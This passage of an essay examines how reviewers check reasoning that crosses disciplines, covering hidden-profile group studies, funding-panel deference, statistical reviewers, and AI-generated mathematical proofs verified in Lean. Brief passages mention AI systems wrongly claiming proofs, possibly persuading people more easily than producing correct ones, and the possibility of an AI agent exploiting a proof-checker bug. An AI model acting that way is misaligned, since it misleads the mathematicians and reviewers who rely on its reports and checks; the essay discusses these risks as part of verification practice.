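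In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only about two of its eight good ones. In one version, each member also read all of B's good points and just one of its bad ones, so B looked best to everyone. In another version, B looked best to two members and C to the other two. In both versions, the four members together had still read all eight of A's good points.

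| What members read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| A part that favoured B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| A part that favoured B or C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Only seven of the 38 groups with divided information chose candidate A, and all seven had at least two members who preferred A from the start. Stasser and Titus had expected a split between B and C to bring out more of the facts, but the split did not help. Of the 56 groups that reached a decision, 52 chose a candidate who had begun with the most supporters or tied for the most. Discussion mainly strengthened whatever opinion was already common, so a panel's agreement after a meeting may add little to what its members thought beforehand.

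Shared facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. Suppose that anyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. A fact that all four members know then has a 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%, chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one member knows. Stasser and Titus also argued that people tend to remember and mention facts that support what they already prefer. After the discussions, members of the groups with divided information remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand. They did not remember significantly more of the winner's bad points, although their colleagues could have told them about several.

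Later experiments have mostly produced the same result. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies and found that groups whose members each had only part of the information were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups where every member had all of it.

The water case is a small hidden profile. Only the chemist knows that 12 is a total, and only the toxicologist knows that the threshold refers to the dissolved form. If each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning their detail, there is a 51% chance that at least one detail comes up, but the other specialist then has to realise why it matters. The chance that both details come up is only 9%.

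It is hard to say whether specialists would do better or worse than the students. Stasser and Titus warned their participants that other members might have different information, and specialists who share a vocabulary may get no such warning. But the students had to hand back their descriptions before the discussion and rely on memory, while a reviewer can consult the report throughout. The word "dissolved" would also have overturned the whole conclusion about the water, while one more good point about a candidate changes little. A fact like that should be easier to act on once somebody has mentioned it.

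### What helps a group share what it knows

More discussion helps only if it covers facts that members don't already share. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Every member received the same half of the information, and the researchers divided the other half among them. The groups spent more time discussing what everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much of the divided information they discussed.

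Good intentions do not seem to be enough for a group to choose well. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports an experiment in which researchers gave all group members the same preferences and paid them for choosing well. Members had no reason to withhold information, yet most groups chose an inferior option.

Specialists may reach the wrong conclusion even after hearing all the facts. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information and then a record of a discussion in which the group had exchanged everything. The readers still hardly ever found the best option, apparently because they judged the new information by what they already preferred. A specialist who likes an argument's conclusion might judge an objection from another field in the same way.

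In an experiment by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, described in *Group composition and decision making*, groups of three tried to identify the guilty suspect in a criminal case. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to get it right. When members held different clues, groups in which at least two people already knew each other were the most successful. People who knew each other pooled their information, whereas strangers tended to add up their opinions. This is a reason to prefer an established team for an argument with many steps between fields, although an editor who needs six fields covered will usually have to recruit strangers.

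*Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a popular summary of this research, lists several other things that help. Members share more when they disagree, although disagreement made no difference in Stasser and Titus's study, and when someone asks them to recall what they know before the meeting. The summary also recommends telling members about each other's expertise. Specialists on a panel usually know who the expert on each subject is. That should encourage a chemist to bring up the chemistry, but interviews with funding panels suggest that it also discourages everyone else from commenting on it.

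### How funding panels judge work from other fields

Three sociologists conducted 81 interviews with people involved in 12 panels that awarded American fellowships in the social sciences and humanities. Most of the interviews were with the 49 panellists, and the rest were with panel chairs and the foundations' programme officers, who organise the meetings.

*Beyond blind faith* (Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow, 2006), the first of two articles on these interviews, describes an unwritten rule that panel members defer to whoever has expertise in the proposal's field. One historian wanted to dispute a colleague's view of some proposals, but accepted that one of them was banal when the colleague, an expert on Russia, reported that there were already 11 books in Russian on its topic. Members regarded doubts about an expert's judgement as a breach of the rules, and such breaches were the most frequent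 source of conflict.

Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow (2009), in *Fairness as Appropriateness*, describe a related rule called *cognitive contextualization*, under which panellists try to judge each proposal by the standards of its own discipline. An anthropologist rated a political scientist's proposal highly because it included a great deal of fieldwork for a political scientist. She would have rated the same proposal lower, for having too little fieldwork, if it had come from another anthropologist.

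The standards differed between disciplines. More than half of the social scientists used what Mallard and colleagues call a positivist style, which favours general hypotheses that researchers can test against cases. About a fifth of the historians used it, and none of the other humanities scholars did. This supports Millgram's claim that fields disagree about what counts as good reasoning, at least in the social sciences and humanities. Thirty-one of the 49 panellists used only one style to explain their judgements. When panellists felt unable to judge a proposal, they usually chose to stay silent rather than argue about methods.

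Panellists also tended to be harsher on proposals from their own field, because they knew enough to see the weaknesses. A panel chair told Lamont and colleagues that the more specialists on the Middle East a panel had, the fewer Middle East proposals it would fund. If reviewers of a cross-field argument behave the same way, each part within a single field will have at least one strict reader, but a step between fields may have only lenient ones, because it lies in nobody's own field.

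### Who asks about the step in between?

Suppose that a panel of this kind reviewed the water report. The other members would accept the chemist's word on the measurement and the toxicologist's on the threshold, so both parts would get the best judgement available. To find the mistake, the toxicologist would have to ask exactly what the chemist had measured. Where people consider it rude to doubt an expert, that question can sound like a challenge to the chemist's competence. The chemist has the same reason not to ask what the threshold refers to.

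When Lamont and colleagues asked panellists what made an interdisciplinary proposal weak, several complained of applicants who borrowed another discipline's theories without applying them properly. Specialists can often recognise the misuse of ideas from their own field, so a panel may give some scrutiny to one side of a step between two fields.

But this kind of objection could cause trouble. On one panel, a political theorist defended a philosophy proposal against an anthropologist, a historian and a scholar of Romance literature. One of the opponents said she normally deferred to people with expertise, but thought this proposal was "stepping outside of his field and into mine". The opponents felt the theorist was dismissing them as non-specialists, and he thought they were prejudiced against political theory. The programme officer took the highly unusual step of calling a vote, and then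 spent part of lunch consoling the theorist. Whether or not the opponents were right about the proposal, they were examining how it used their field. Mallard and colleagues count only three disputes this serious across the 12 panels.

Another of the three was about the word "measure." A geography applicant had promised to measure a change over time. An economist took this to mean quantitative measurement and objected that the proposal gave no method for it. A historian thought the applicant meant a qualitative assessment and accused the economist of imposing one discipline's standards on another. The historian said they had seven minutes to discuss the proposal, too little to settle what the word meant. The panel funded it without reaching a consensus, and the historian believed this was partly because the others wanted to avoid a bigger fight. Unlike the chemist and the toxicologist, these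 two noticed that they understood the word differently, but they never found out which of them had understood the applicant.

The interviews are better evidence of how panellists treated each other than of how accurately they judged proposals. Almost every panellist thought the process had been fair and the panel had picked the best proposals, but nobody checked whether those proposals were the best. The sociologists observed only three panels and otherwise relied on what people told them. The panels were also choosing among plans for research and had far more proposals than they could fund, so they could reject a doubtful one without working out what was wrong with it. People who have to decide whether a finished argument is sound might question each other more closely.

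The interviews also cannot show that mixing disciplines causes the deference. Mallard and colleagues had hoped to compare these panels with single-discipline ones at the National Science Foundation, but the foundation's lawyers refused them access.

### The case for deference

Panellists had good reasons to defer. The historian who gave way on the Russian topic could not have known about the 11 books and, had they not deferred, would have supported a proposal with little new in it. Hardwig's doubts about laymen's objections also apply here, since a panel that gave every objection equal weight would waste much of its time and reject some sound work.

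Deference also protects small or unfashionable disciplines. If panellists applied their own standards to every proposal, those from the largest or most confident discipline could impose their methods on the rest. Most panellists believed that open debate about methods would make meetings more tense and less fair. The economist's objection to "measure" might have been an example of what they feared.

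On the whole, panellists reported that specialists did not exploit this trust to favour their own disciplines, and were often the toughest critics of work in their field. However, colleagues described two philosophers as very eager to see philosophy among the winners, perhaps because it received few awards. A historian admitted that it was easy to be strict with history proposals because history did so well anyway.

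These are good arguments for letting the chemist decide whether the measurement is accurate, but they don't apply to the steps between fields, where the panel, like the town council, has nobody to defer to.

Katri Huutoniemi, who has also studied funding panels, argues in *Interdisciplinarity as academic accountability* that the rest of academia should scrutinise each discipline's priorities and procedures, and that this would make academia more than the sum of its disciplines. Outsiders will sometimes criticise things they do not understand. But an expert can answer a mistaken question about a step between fields in a minute or two, and if nobody asks, the argument may reach a false conclusion.

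### Depending on a colleague whose work one can partly judge

How much a panellist should defer to a colleague depends on how much of the colleague's work they can follow. In *Opaque and translucent epistemic dependence in collaborative scientific practice* (2014), Susann Wagenknecht distinguishes two forms of dependence between scientists. Dependence is *opaque* if a scientist lacks the expertise to assess a colleague's contribution, and *translucent* to the extent that the scientist could assess it but relies on the colleague anyway. Many cases fall between the two.

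A toxicologist who relies on a chemist's measurement probably cannot judge how the chemist calibrated the instrument, and has to take that on trust. But asking whether the result is a total or a dissolved concentration takes very little chemistry, and a toxicologist can understand the answer. A toxicologist who defers to the chemist on everything in chemistry treats both matters as equally hard to judge.

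Something similar may have happened on the funding panels. One political scientist told Mallard and colleagues, "I tend to shut up on the history ones". But he also considered himself someone who did historical analysis, so he could presumably have judged at least part of those proposals, and the panel may have missed a useful question because he stayed quiet.

A simple question would not be enough to check other steps between fields. Before the TGN1412 trial, for example, nobody had compared the drug's target cells in humans and monkeys. Asking for that comparison would still have shown that the argument relied on an untested premise.

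People can make their dependence on each other more translucent by learning about each other's fields. Montuschi (2025), in *Scientific collaboration*, sets out three ways of integrating disciplines, taken from the philosopher J. Britt Holbrook. Specialists can work towards a common understanding, learn the other discipline's language as a native speaker would, or invent a limited shared language for the task. Learning a discipline this thoroughly would presumably help most with difficult steps between fields, but it can take years. For a single word such as "measure" or "concentration", an agreed definition would be enough, and a panel could write one down before judging the argument.

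### What one more specialist adds

A more familiar remedy is to recruit another specialist, which the Spanish medical journal *Medicina Clínica* tested in a randomised trial of 129 manuscripts (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007, *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*). Every manuscript went to two clinical reviewers, and about half were randomly assigned an additional reviewer with statistical expertise. In a separate random assignment, the clinical reviewers of about half the manuscripts received a checklist of what a good paper should report.

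Fourteen manuscripts missed the deadline for revisions, which left 115. Two raters, who did not know which kind of review each paper had received, scored the first and last versions on 36 items worth one to five points each, for a total between 36 and 180. The first versions averaged 84.5. The average rose by 4.5 points with neither a statistical reviewer nor the checklist, 4.7 with only the checklist, 9.1 with only a statistical reviewer, and 11.3 with both.

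Cobo and colleagues estimated that the statistical reviewer added 5.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 to 6.7. That interval looks too narrow. They give the variability of the improvements as 6.4 points, and if this is the standard deviation, groups of 55 and 60 papers should produce an interval from about 3.2 to 7.8. With either interval, the effect is clearly positive but modest, equivalent to raising five or six of the 36 items by one point each. The checklist added an estimated 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

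The same team had already run a smaller trial of 43 manuscripts at the journal, but its main result was not significant. A systematic review, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combined that trial with the part of the later one that did not involve checklists. Across 105 manuscripts, adding a statistical reviewer raised quality by 0.58 standard deviations (95% interval 0.19 to 0.98). Both trials took place at one journal, so the benefit could be quite different elsewhere.

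The trial cannot separate the value of statistical expertise from the value of a third reader. Different reviewers of the same paper often raise different criticisms, so a third clinician might also have improved the manuscripts. To test this, the researchers would have had to send some papers to three clinical reviewers.

The pattern of improvements suggests that expertise mattered. Ten items improved significantly. The largest gain, half a point on the five-point scale, was in the description of quantitative methods, followed by the clear reporting of results, and then by study design. None of the ten concerned a paper's discussion section, where the raters judged whether the authors had generalised too far or stated their conclusions too strongly. Those discussion items are the closest to a step between fields, because they concern what a statistical result means for patients. The trial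 was too small to rule out a benefit there, but it gives no good evidence of one.

The raters also judged how well each paper reported its research, not whether its conclusion was true. A statistician could persuade the authors to describe their sample properly without noticing that it was the wrong sample for the medical question. On this evidence, an extra specialist is useful for the part of an argument in their own field, as a statistician would have been at Sally Clark's trial.

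### Would generalists do better?

A panel could also recruit people who have each worked in several of the fields. They could judge more of each other's work, and some of them might know both of the fields that a step connects. In *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, Risha, Lin and colleagues used a database of about 29 million journal articles to compare interdisciplinary teams made up entirely of generalists with teams made up entirely of specialists. They classified scientists as specialists if at least half of their papers were in a single field, out of 292.

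Generalist teams were 31% more likely to write a highly "disruptive" paper, one that later researchers tend to cite without also citing the work it built on. The comparison accounted for team size, year of publication and the members' average career age. But scientists choose their own teams and topics, so generalists may attempt different kinds of research. Citations also measure influence, and an influential paper can combine two fields in a new way but get the connection wrong.

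Generalists may be better at checking the steps between fields, but they are becoming harder to find. Risha and colleagues estimate that generalists fell from about 49% of scientists in the 1960s to 36% in the 2010s. Someone who has published in both chemistry and toxicology would be a good choice for the water report, but might be no better than anyone else at checking a step between toxicology and law.

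## What happened when mathematicians checked AI proofs that cross fields?

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. The proof relied on algebraic number theory, a very different branch of mathematics. Nine mathematicians from outside the company then published a shorter version, which they describe as human-verified, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Each added personal comments, and several mentioned how much of the mathematics they had already known, so readers can see who could judge which parts.

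### How many points can be one unit apart?

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be one unit apart. Placing the points one unit apart in a line gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Finer grids give more pairs. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, each point away from the edge is one unit from 12 others. Four of these are five steps away along its row or column. The other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, which is also one unit because 3² + 4² = 5². Each pair contains two points, so a large grid has about six pairs per point. With a spacing of 1/65, there are about 18.

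Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than such grids. Specifically, he thought that for any power above 1, the number of pairs stays below n raised to that power (n^1.001, for example) once n is large enough. The OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, later showed that δ can be 0.014. At that rate, the number of pairs per point grows by about 1% each time the number of points doubles.

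### From number fields to points in a plane

Points in a plane can stand for complex numbers, and two points are one unit apart when their difference has size 1. The grid with spacing 1/5 has many such pairs because it contains 12 numbers of size 1, such as (3 + 4i)/5, and adding any of them to a grid point gives another grid point one unit away. The task is therefore to find a *lattice*, a regular arrangement like a grid, that contains many elements of size 1.

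The new construction starts in a space with f complex coordinates, where f can be as large as we like. We assume that a lattice in this space has at least u^f special elements, whose coordinates all have size 1. We take every lattice point in the region where all coordinates have size at most R. Adding a special element to a point well inside this region gives another lattice point in the region. We then keep only one coordinate of each point, which leaves a set of points in an ordinary plane. Any two points that differed by a special element are now exactly one unit apart.

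A geometric lemma counts the points and the pairs. Let δ be a distance such that any two lattice points differ by at least δ in some coordinate (this is not the δ in Sawin's exponent), and let v measure how thinly the lattice fills the space compared with that distance. The lemma, which may first shift the lattice slightly, gives

points ≤ (9R²/δ²)^f and 2 × pairs ≥ (πuR²/4vδ²)^f.

Both quantities can grow exponentially with f, so the comparison depends on which bracket is larger. R and δ cancel, and the second bracket is larger exactly when u > 36v/π. If the brackets were 10 and 12, for example, there would be at most 10^f points and roughly 12^f pairs, which is at least the number of points to the power 1.08. That power stays the same as f grows, as the disproof requires.

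A second lemma uses number theory to supply the special elements. The number 5 is prime among the ordinary integers, but it splits into (2 + i)(2 − i) when complex numbers are allowed. Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has size 1, as does any non-zero complex number divided by its mirror image. *Number fields* are larger systems of numbers in which a prime can split into many more factors. In the fields that Alon and colleagues use, the prime 101 splits into f mirror-image pairs. There are k + 1 ways to use each pair in building a fraction, where k is any whole number we choose, so there are (k + 1)^f combinations. Only some of these lead to actual numbers in the field, but a known bound limits the loss to a factor of r^(2f), where r is 510,510. So u is at least (k + 1)/r².

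In these fields v can be r/2, so the condition u > 36v/π becomes k + 1 > 18r³/π, which is about 7.6 × 10^17. We can choose k that large. The fractions then have denominators with about three quintillion digits, but the argument still works because δ cancelled out. The large denominators do make the improvement tiny, with a power of about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, and Sawin had to choose more carefully to reach 1.014.

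The argument also requires infinitely many such fields, so that f can keep growing while r stays fixed. A theorem by Golod and Shafarevich guarantees this if a certain group with five generators has at most 5²/4 = 6.25 relations between them. Alon and colleagues show that the group has at most six.

The inequality u > 36v/π is the main link between the number theory, which provides values for u and v, and the geometry, which needs u to be large enough compared with v. A reader could miss a mismatch between the two lemmas, much like the one in the water report, because both mention "absolute value 1". The number-theoretic lemma produces elements that have absolute value 1 in one coordinate, whereas the geometric lemma needs absolute value 1 in every coordinate. In a general number field, the first does not imply the second. Alon and colleagues avoid the problem by using a CM field, in which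 an element that has absolute value 1 in one coordinate has it in all of them. They state this condition explicitly, so a reader can check it in a minute.

### Who could judge which part?

OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew some of the number theory, particularly the work of Golod and Shafarevich. He soon convinced himself that it was correct, but he felt that the problem's context was far from his expertise and left it to others to say how interesting the problem was. Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood had never come across the problem before. Victor Wang knew it mainly from a lecture more than ten years earlier.

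Timothy Gowers had the opposite difficulty. He had thought a little about the problem but lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. He still wrote that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and he had been asked for a quick opinion. By then he had seen the reactions of people who understood the proof. Relying on their judgment in this way is epistemic dependence, so his endorsement adds no further check of the number theory, and the nine names represent fewer than nine separate checks.

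The division of expertise mattered less here than it seems to, despite the resemblance to the panels in earlier sections. Litt lacked knowledge of the problem's history and importance, but the proof's soundness doesn't depend on either. The geometric lemma takes about half a page and mostly compares volumes, so a number theorist can follow it without training in combinatorial geometry. According to Wang, the whole argument takes a few pages and needs only the algebraic number theory in a first- or second-semester graduate course. Several of the nine could therefore have checked both parts and the connection between them on their own, although only Litt mentions being asked to.

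This case is a weaker example of an argument nobody can check from end to end than it first appears, because a number theorist could easily learn enough geometry to follow the whole proof. A geometer who didn't know the number theory would first need something like a graduate course in it. Even a complete check relied on published theorems. Alon and colleagues thank ChatGPT for helping them find a convenient reference for one of these, a bound on how many combinations are lost.

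The proof was short partly because people had simplified it. The model's own version used several primes and had to balance them against each other. After reading it, Sawin saw that one prime was enough. Wang suspects that people would have been less willing to spend time on the details if the final version had been a bit longer.

Few AI proofs will receive this much attention. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once in October 2026. Three have since been retracted because of a sign error. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Terence Tao calls the result "proof indigestion", meaning that AI systems produce proofs faster than people can understand and explain them. Tao considers a problem really solved only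 if somebody can give a talk on the solution and answer questions.

Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had met a month earlier to look for one and had spent as much time on it as they spent on the AI's solution. But nobody had a reason to bring them together, as with the two literatures that Swanson combined. She also pointed out that a success like this hides all the times an AI system wrongly claimed to have a proof. She expects that in many cases it will be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. A panel whose members defer to one another would be especially easy to convince, because each member has to be satisfied with only one part.

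### A proof that its own author could not fully judge

On 20 November 2026, two proposed proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared. Alessandro Masullo had written one without AI. It was 940 pages long, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that about eight hours after the release of Masullo's proof, people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the other proof with the company's AI, Claude. It was 17 million lines long, and within a day other people had established that it was correct.

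The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Alpöge and Claude proved this and a generalisation of it to related functions.

Their argument is a much better example of the checking problem than the unit distance proof, even though it stays within mathematics. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Alpöge admitted to having little mastery of some of the theory, and released no written proof because the drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages. A panel reading it would have needed specialists in many branches of number theory and would have taken years.

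Instead, Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small part of Lean called the kernel does the checking. It applies the same rules to steps in algebra, steps in analysis and steps that lead from one to the other.

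Formalizing a proof in Lean removes a weakness of Hardwig's chain of trust, which holds only if the people who use a result mean the same thing by it as the people who established it. In Lean, a step can use an earlier result only in the exact form in which it was proved. Lean therefore checks the reasoning from start to finish, and the people who run it do not need to understand any of the fields.

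The Riemann proof joins two fields in this way. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how the proof's arithmetic part establishes an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. The analytic part then shows that zeros in the wrong place would break that limit. Two separate kernels also checked part of the analysis on its own, with the limit as an explicit assumption, so someone who knows only the analysis can see exactly what the arithmetic must prove.

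Formal proofs used to take too much work for this to matter much. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 years of human work and came to 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### What people still had to check

Eight days before the Riemann proof appeared, Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four. Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, has had more than 700 contributors.

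| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem people have in mind? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's version |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Several separately written checkers accepted it |

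People still have to judge whether a formal statement says what was intended. Buzzard gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false but looks right at a glance. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are natural numbers. In Lean, zero is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, but a mistake that makes a theorem trivially true is more dangerous. If someone accidentally wrote a condition that no number can meet, Lean's kernel would accept a one-line proof.

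For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk was small. Loeffler and Stoll published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The statement is also short, and it mentions only the zeta function and a few basic facts about complex numbers, with none of the advanced theory that the proof uses. To check that Lean proved the right theorem, a reader therefore needs to understand only the fields that appear in the statement.

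Other statements are much harder to vet. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a hurried reader could easily take "comes with Lean code" to mean "proved in Lean".

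A proof can also rest on hidden assumptions. Lean accepts *axioms* without proof, so anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by declaring it an axiom. Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on. Sutherland (2026) ran this test in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* and found only Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026) got the same result on different computers in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and a second kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the results depend on.

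The checkers themselves can also be faulty. In July 2026, Lean's kernel and an outdated version of a second checker both accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem. Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, still thought independent checkers were worthwhile, because the false proof had needed a different bug in each program. Lean's developers fixed their bug within days, and the other checker's developers had already fixed theirs.

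The developers also built a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof of its own reliability. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this proof rules out programming mistakes in the checking procedure. The proof still assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it cannot rule out faults in the software that turns con-leche into a working program. The developers wrote a version in another programming language to guard against those faults. Con-leche checked the Riemann proof in just over three minutes on Sutherland's computer.

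Claude wrote both the proof and, under close human supervision, con-leche, the checker that Sutherland and Rubinstein used to run their tests. A blind spot in Claude could therefore have led to related errors in the proof and the checking. But Chris Bailey wrote another of the checkers, nanoda, and dozens of other people reproduced the compilation. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, also reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. Together, the evidence leaves very little doubt that the theorem is true.

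On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of its earlier length. Rubinstein confirmed the next day that the new version proves exactly the same statements and that six kernels accept it. People have been slower to understand the proof. Rubinstein's guide to it, which he wrote with three AI systems, was 265 pages long by 22 November and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them, and put this one last.

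A Lean check also covers only the proof written in Lean. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying one of OpenAI's results does not match the written proof. The theorem can still be right, but someone who borrows an intermediate step from the written proof cannot assume that Lean has checked it.

### Could a proof assistant have checked the water report?

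Suppose someone at the town hall writes the water report in Lean. They define the total and dissolved concentrations as separate quantities, enter the chemist's 12 for the total and the toxicologist's threshold of 10 for the dissolved form, and try to prove that the water is harmful. The kernel rejects the proof because nothing connects the two quantities. To get it accepted, they have to add the assumption that when the total is 12, at least 10 is dissolved. Similarly, Meadow's calculation in the Clark case would have needed an explicit assumption of independence.

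This would have been an improvement because it would have exposed the missing assumption. But the kernel would accept the proof whether or not the assumption was true. Mathematicians can remove an assumption by proving it, as Alpöge and Claude did until only the standard axioms were left. The dissolved share of a compound in a town's water doesn't follow from any axioms, so someone has to measure it from a sample.

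The check would also have failed if the author had used a single quantity called "concentration" for both numbers, because Lean would then have accepted a valid proof that the water was harmful. Buzzard's first question is harder to answer here than in mathematics, because someone has to compare the formal definition with what the chemist did to a bottle of water rather than with a precise idea.

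A valid proof stays valid whatever else we learn, but most reasoning outside mathematics can be undermined by further facts, called defeaters. Adding the premise that there are no defeaters would make such reasoning deductive, but someone would then have to establish that premise without a complete list of what to look for. Using probabilities does not remove the difficulty. Lean could check Shogenji's theorem about when support passes along a chain, but only data could show whether the theorem's condition holds for a particular drug.

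Some results about the equations of physics were formally proved in 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time if a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. A Lean proof accompanied the announcement. In November, Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with extensive help from AI, proved that solutions of the simpler Euler equations can break down without any outside force. Their proof also has a Lean version.

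These proofs establish what follows from the equations, but not how well the equations describe a real fluid. Shortly before the first announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that settling whether such solutions can break down would not radically change how people model the weather or the climate, because they already know from experience what computer models of fluids can and cannot do. A meteorologist using one of the new theorems would still need measurements to show that the air behaves as the equations assume.

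## Whose task should it be to check the steps between fields?

A proof assistant can check the steps between fields once someone has written the whole argument in a formal language. Most arguments about drugs, aircraft or drinking water will never be written that way, so people have to check these steps, and panels of specialists often don't. Philosophers disagree about who should do it. Engineers and journal editors have had to assign the task to someone, with mixed results.

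### Translators or sealed boxes

Millgram wants some people to work between fields and help each side understand the other. He thinks philosophers could do this because they have always paid special attention to arguments, but they would first have to take a lasting interest in how other fields argue. He also suggests training some people in two fields.

Nguyen objects that people can understand a borrowed argument without knowing when it fails. His alternative comes from computer programming. Beginners tend to let every part of a program access the inner workings of every other part, which causes chaos once several people start changing the code. Experienced programmers divide the program into modules. Each module accepts a few specified inputs, returns a few specified outputs and hides everything in between. The people who write a video game, for example, only need to know what to send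 to the software that drives a particular screen. They usually have no idea how that software works, and they expect it to change several times during the life of the game.

In research, Nguyen would have each field export a few well-specified results along with the conditions for using them, as the laboratory does in his example of the dopamine test. The laboratory can publish its full method for anyone to study, but a cancer researcher who needs a dopamine level should order the test rather than try to adapt the method. Nguyen would also keep the philosophers at the borders between fields, to make sure that the results passed across are clear and stable.

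The number of possible pairs of fields is a reason to prefer this scheme. If science has 292 fields, as Risha and colleagues counted them, they form 42,486 possible pairs. A person trained in two fields covers one pair. If each field wrote instructions for using its own results, 292 sets would cover them all. The comparison is a little unfair, because most pairs of fields never exchange anything and one set of instructions may not suit every field that uses the results. But Nguyen reaches a similar conclusion without the numbers. He thinks double training is worthwhile only where two fields meet often, as aeronautics and chemical engineering do in the design of jet engines. Elsewhere, a doubly trained person can check one argument, but the ordinary specialists are no better able to check the next one after that person leaves.

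He admits that users of sealed results cannot easily adapt them to new circumstances and have to trust the makers more.

### What each remedy would catch

In the water case, a narrow interface would have worked well. The chemist's result would have been labelled "total concentration", and the toxicologist's threshold would have been labelled "compare only with dissolved concentration". Anyone at the town hall could have seen the mismatch without knowing any chemistry or toxicology. A translator would probably have found the mistake too, but at greater expense. Both specialists already knew the condition that mattered and only had to write it down.

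The TGN1412 trial went wrong because of a condition that nobody had thought to state. The results in monkeys held for humans only if the same immune cells carried the drug's target in both species. Even if the people who tested the antibody on monkeys had carefully reported the species, the dose and the length of the study, they would still have left out this condition.

A narrow interface might even have made this condition harder to find, because someone who hears only that monkeys tolerated the drug has less reason for suspicion than someone who can see which cells the drug reached. A person trained in both human and monkey immunology would have been more likely to notice the question, though they would not have known the answer either. The question would also have been easier to notice on a form that asked what the two species must have in common for the result to carry over and what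 evidence there was that they did, because a blank answer would have been a warning.

This suggests combining the remedies, which Millgram's reply to his critics partly does. He wants philosophers to develop standards for the "protocols" by which fields import and export results, and he cites Nguyen's blood test as similar in spirit. If several fields ran into similar trouble, Millgram would inspect the field that supplies all of them, including how it packages its exports. Neither philosopher explains who could make a field change its exports if the inspectors found something wrong.

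### Do experts owe an explanation?

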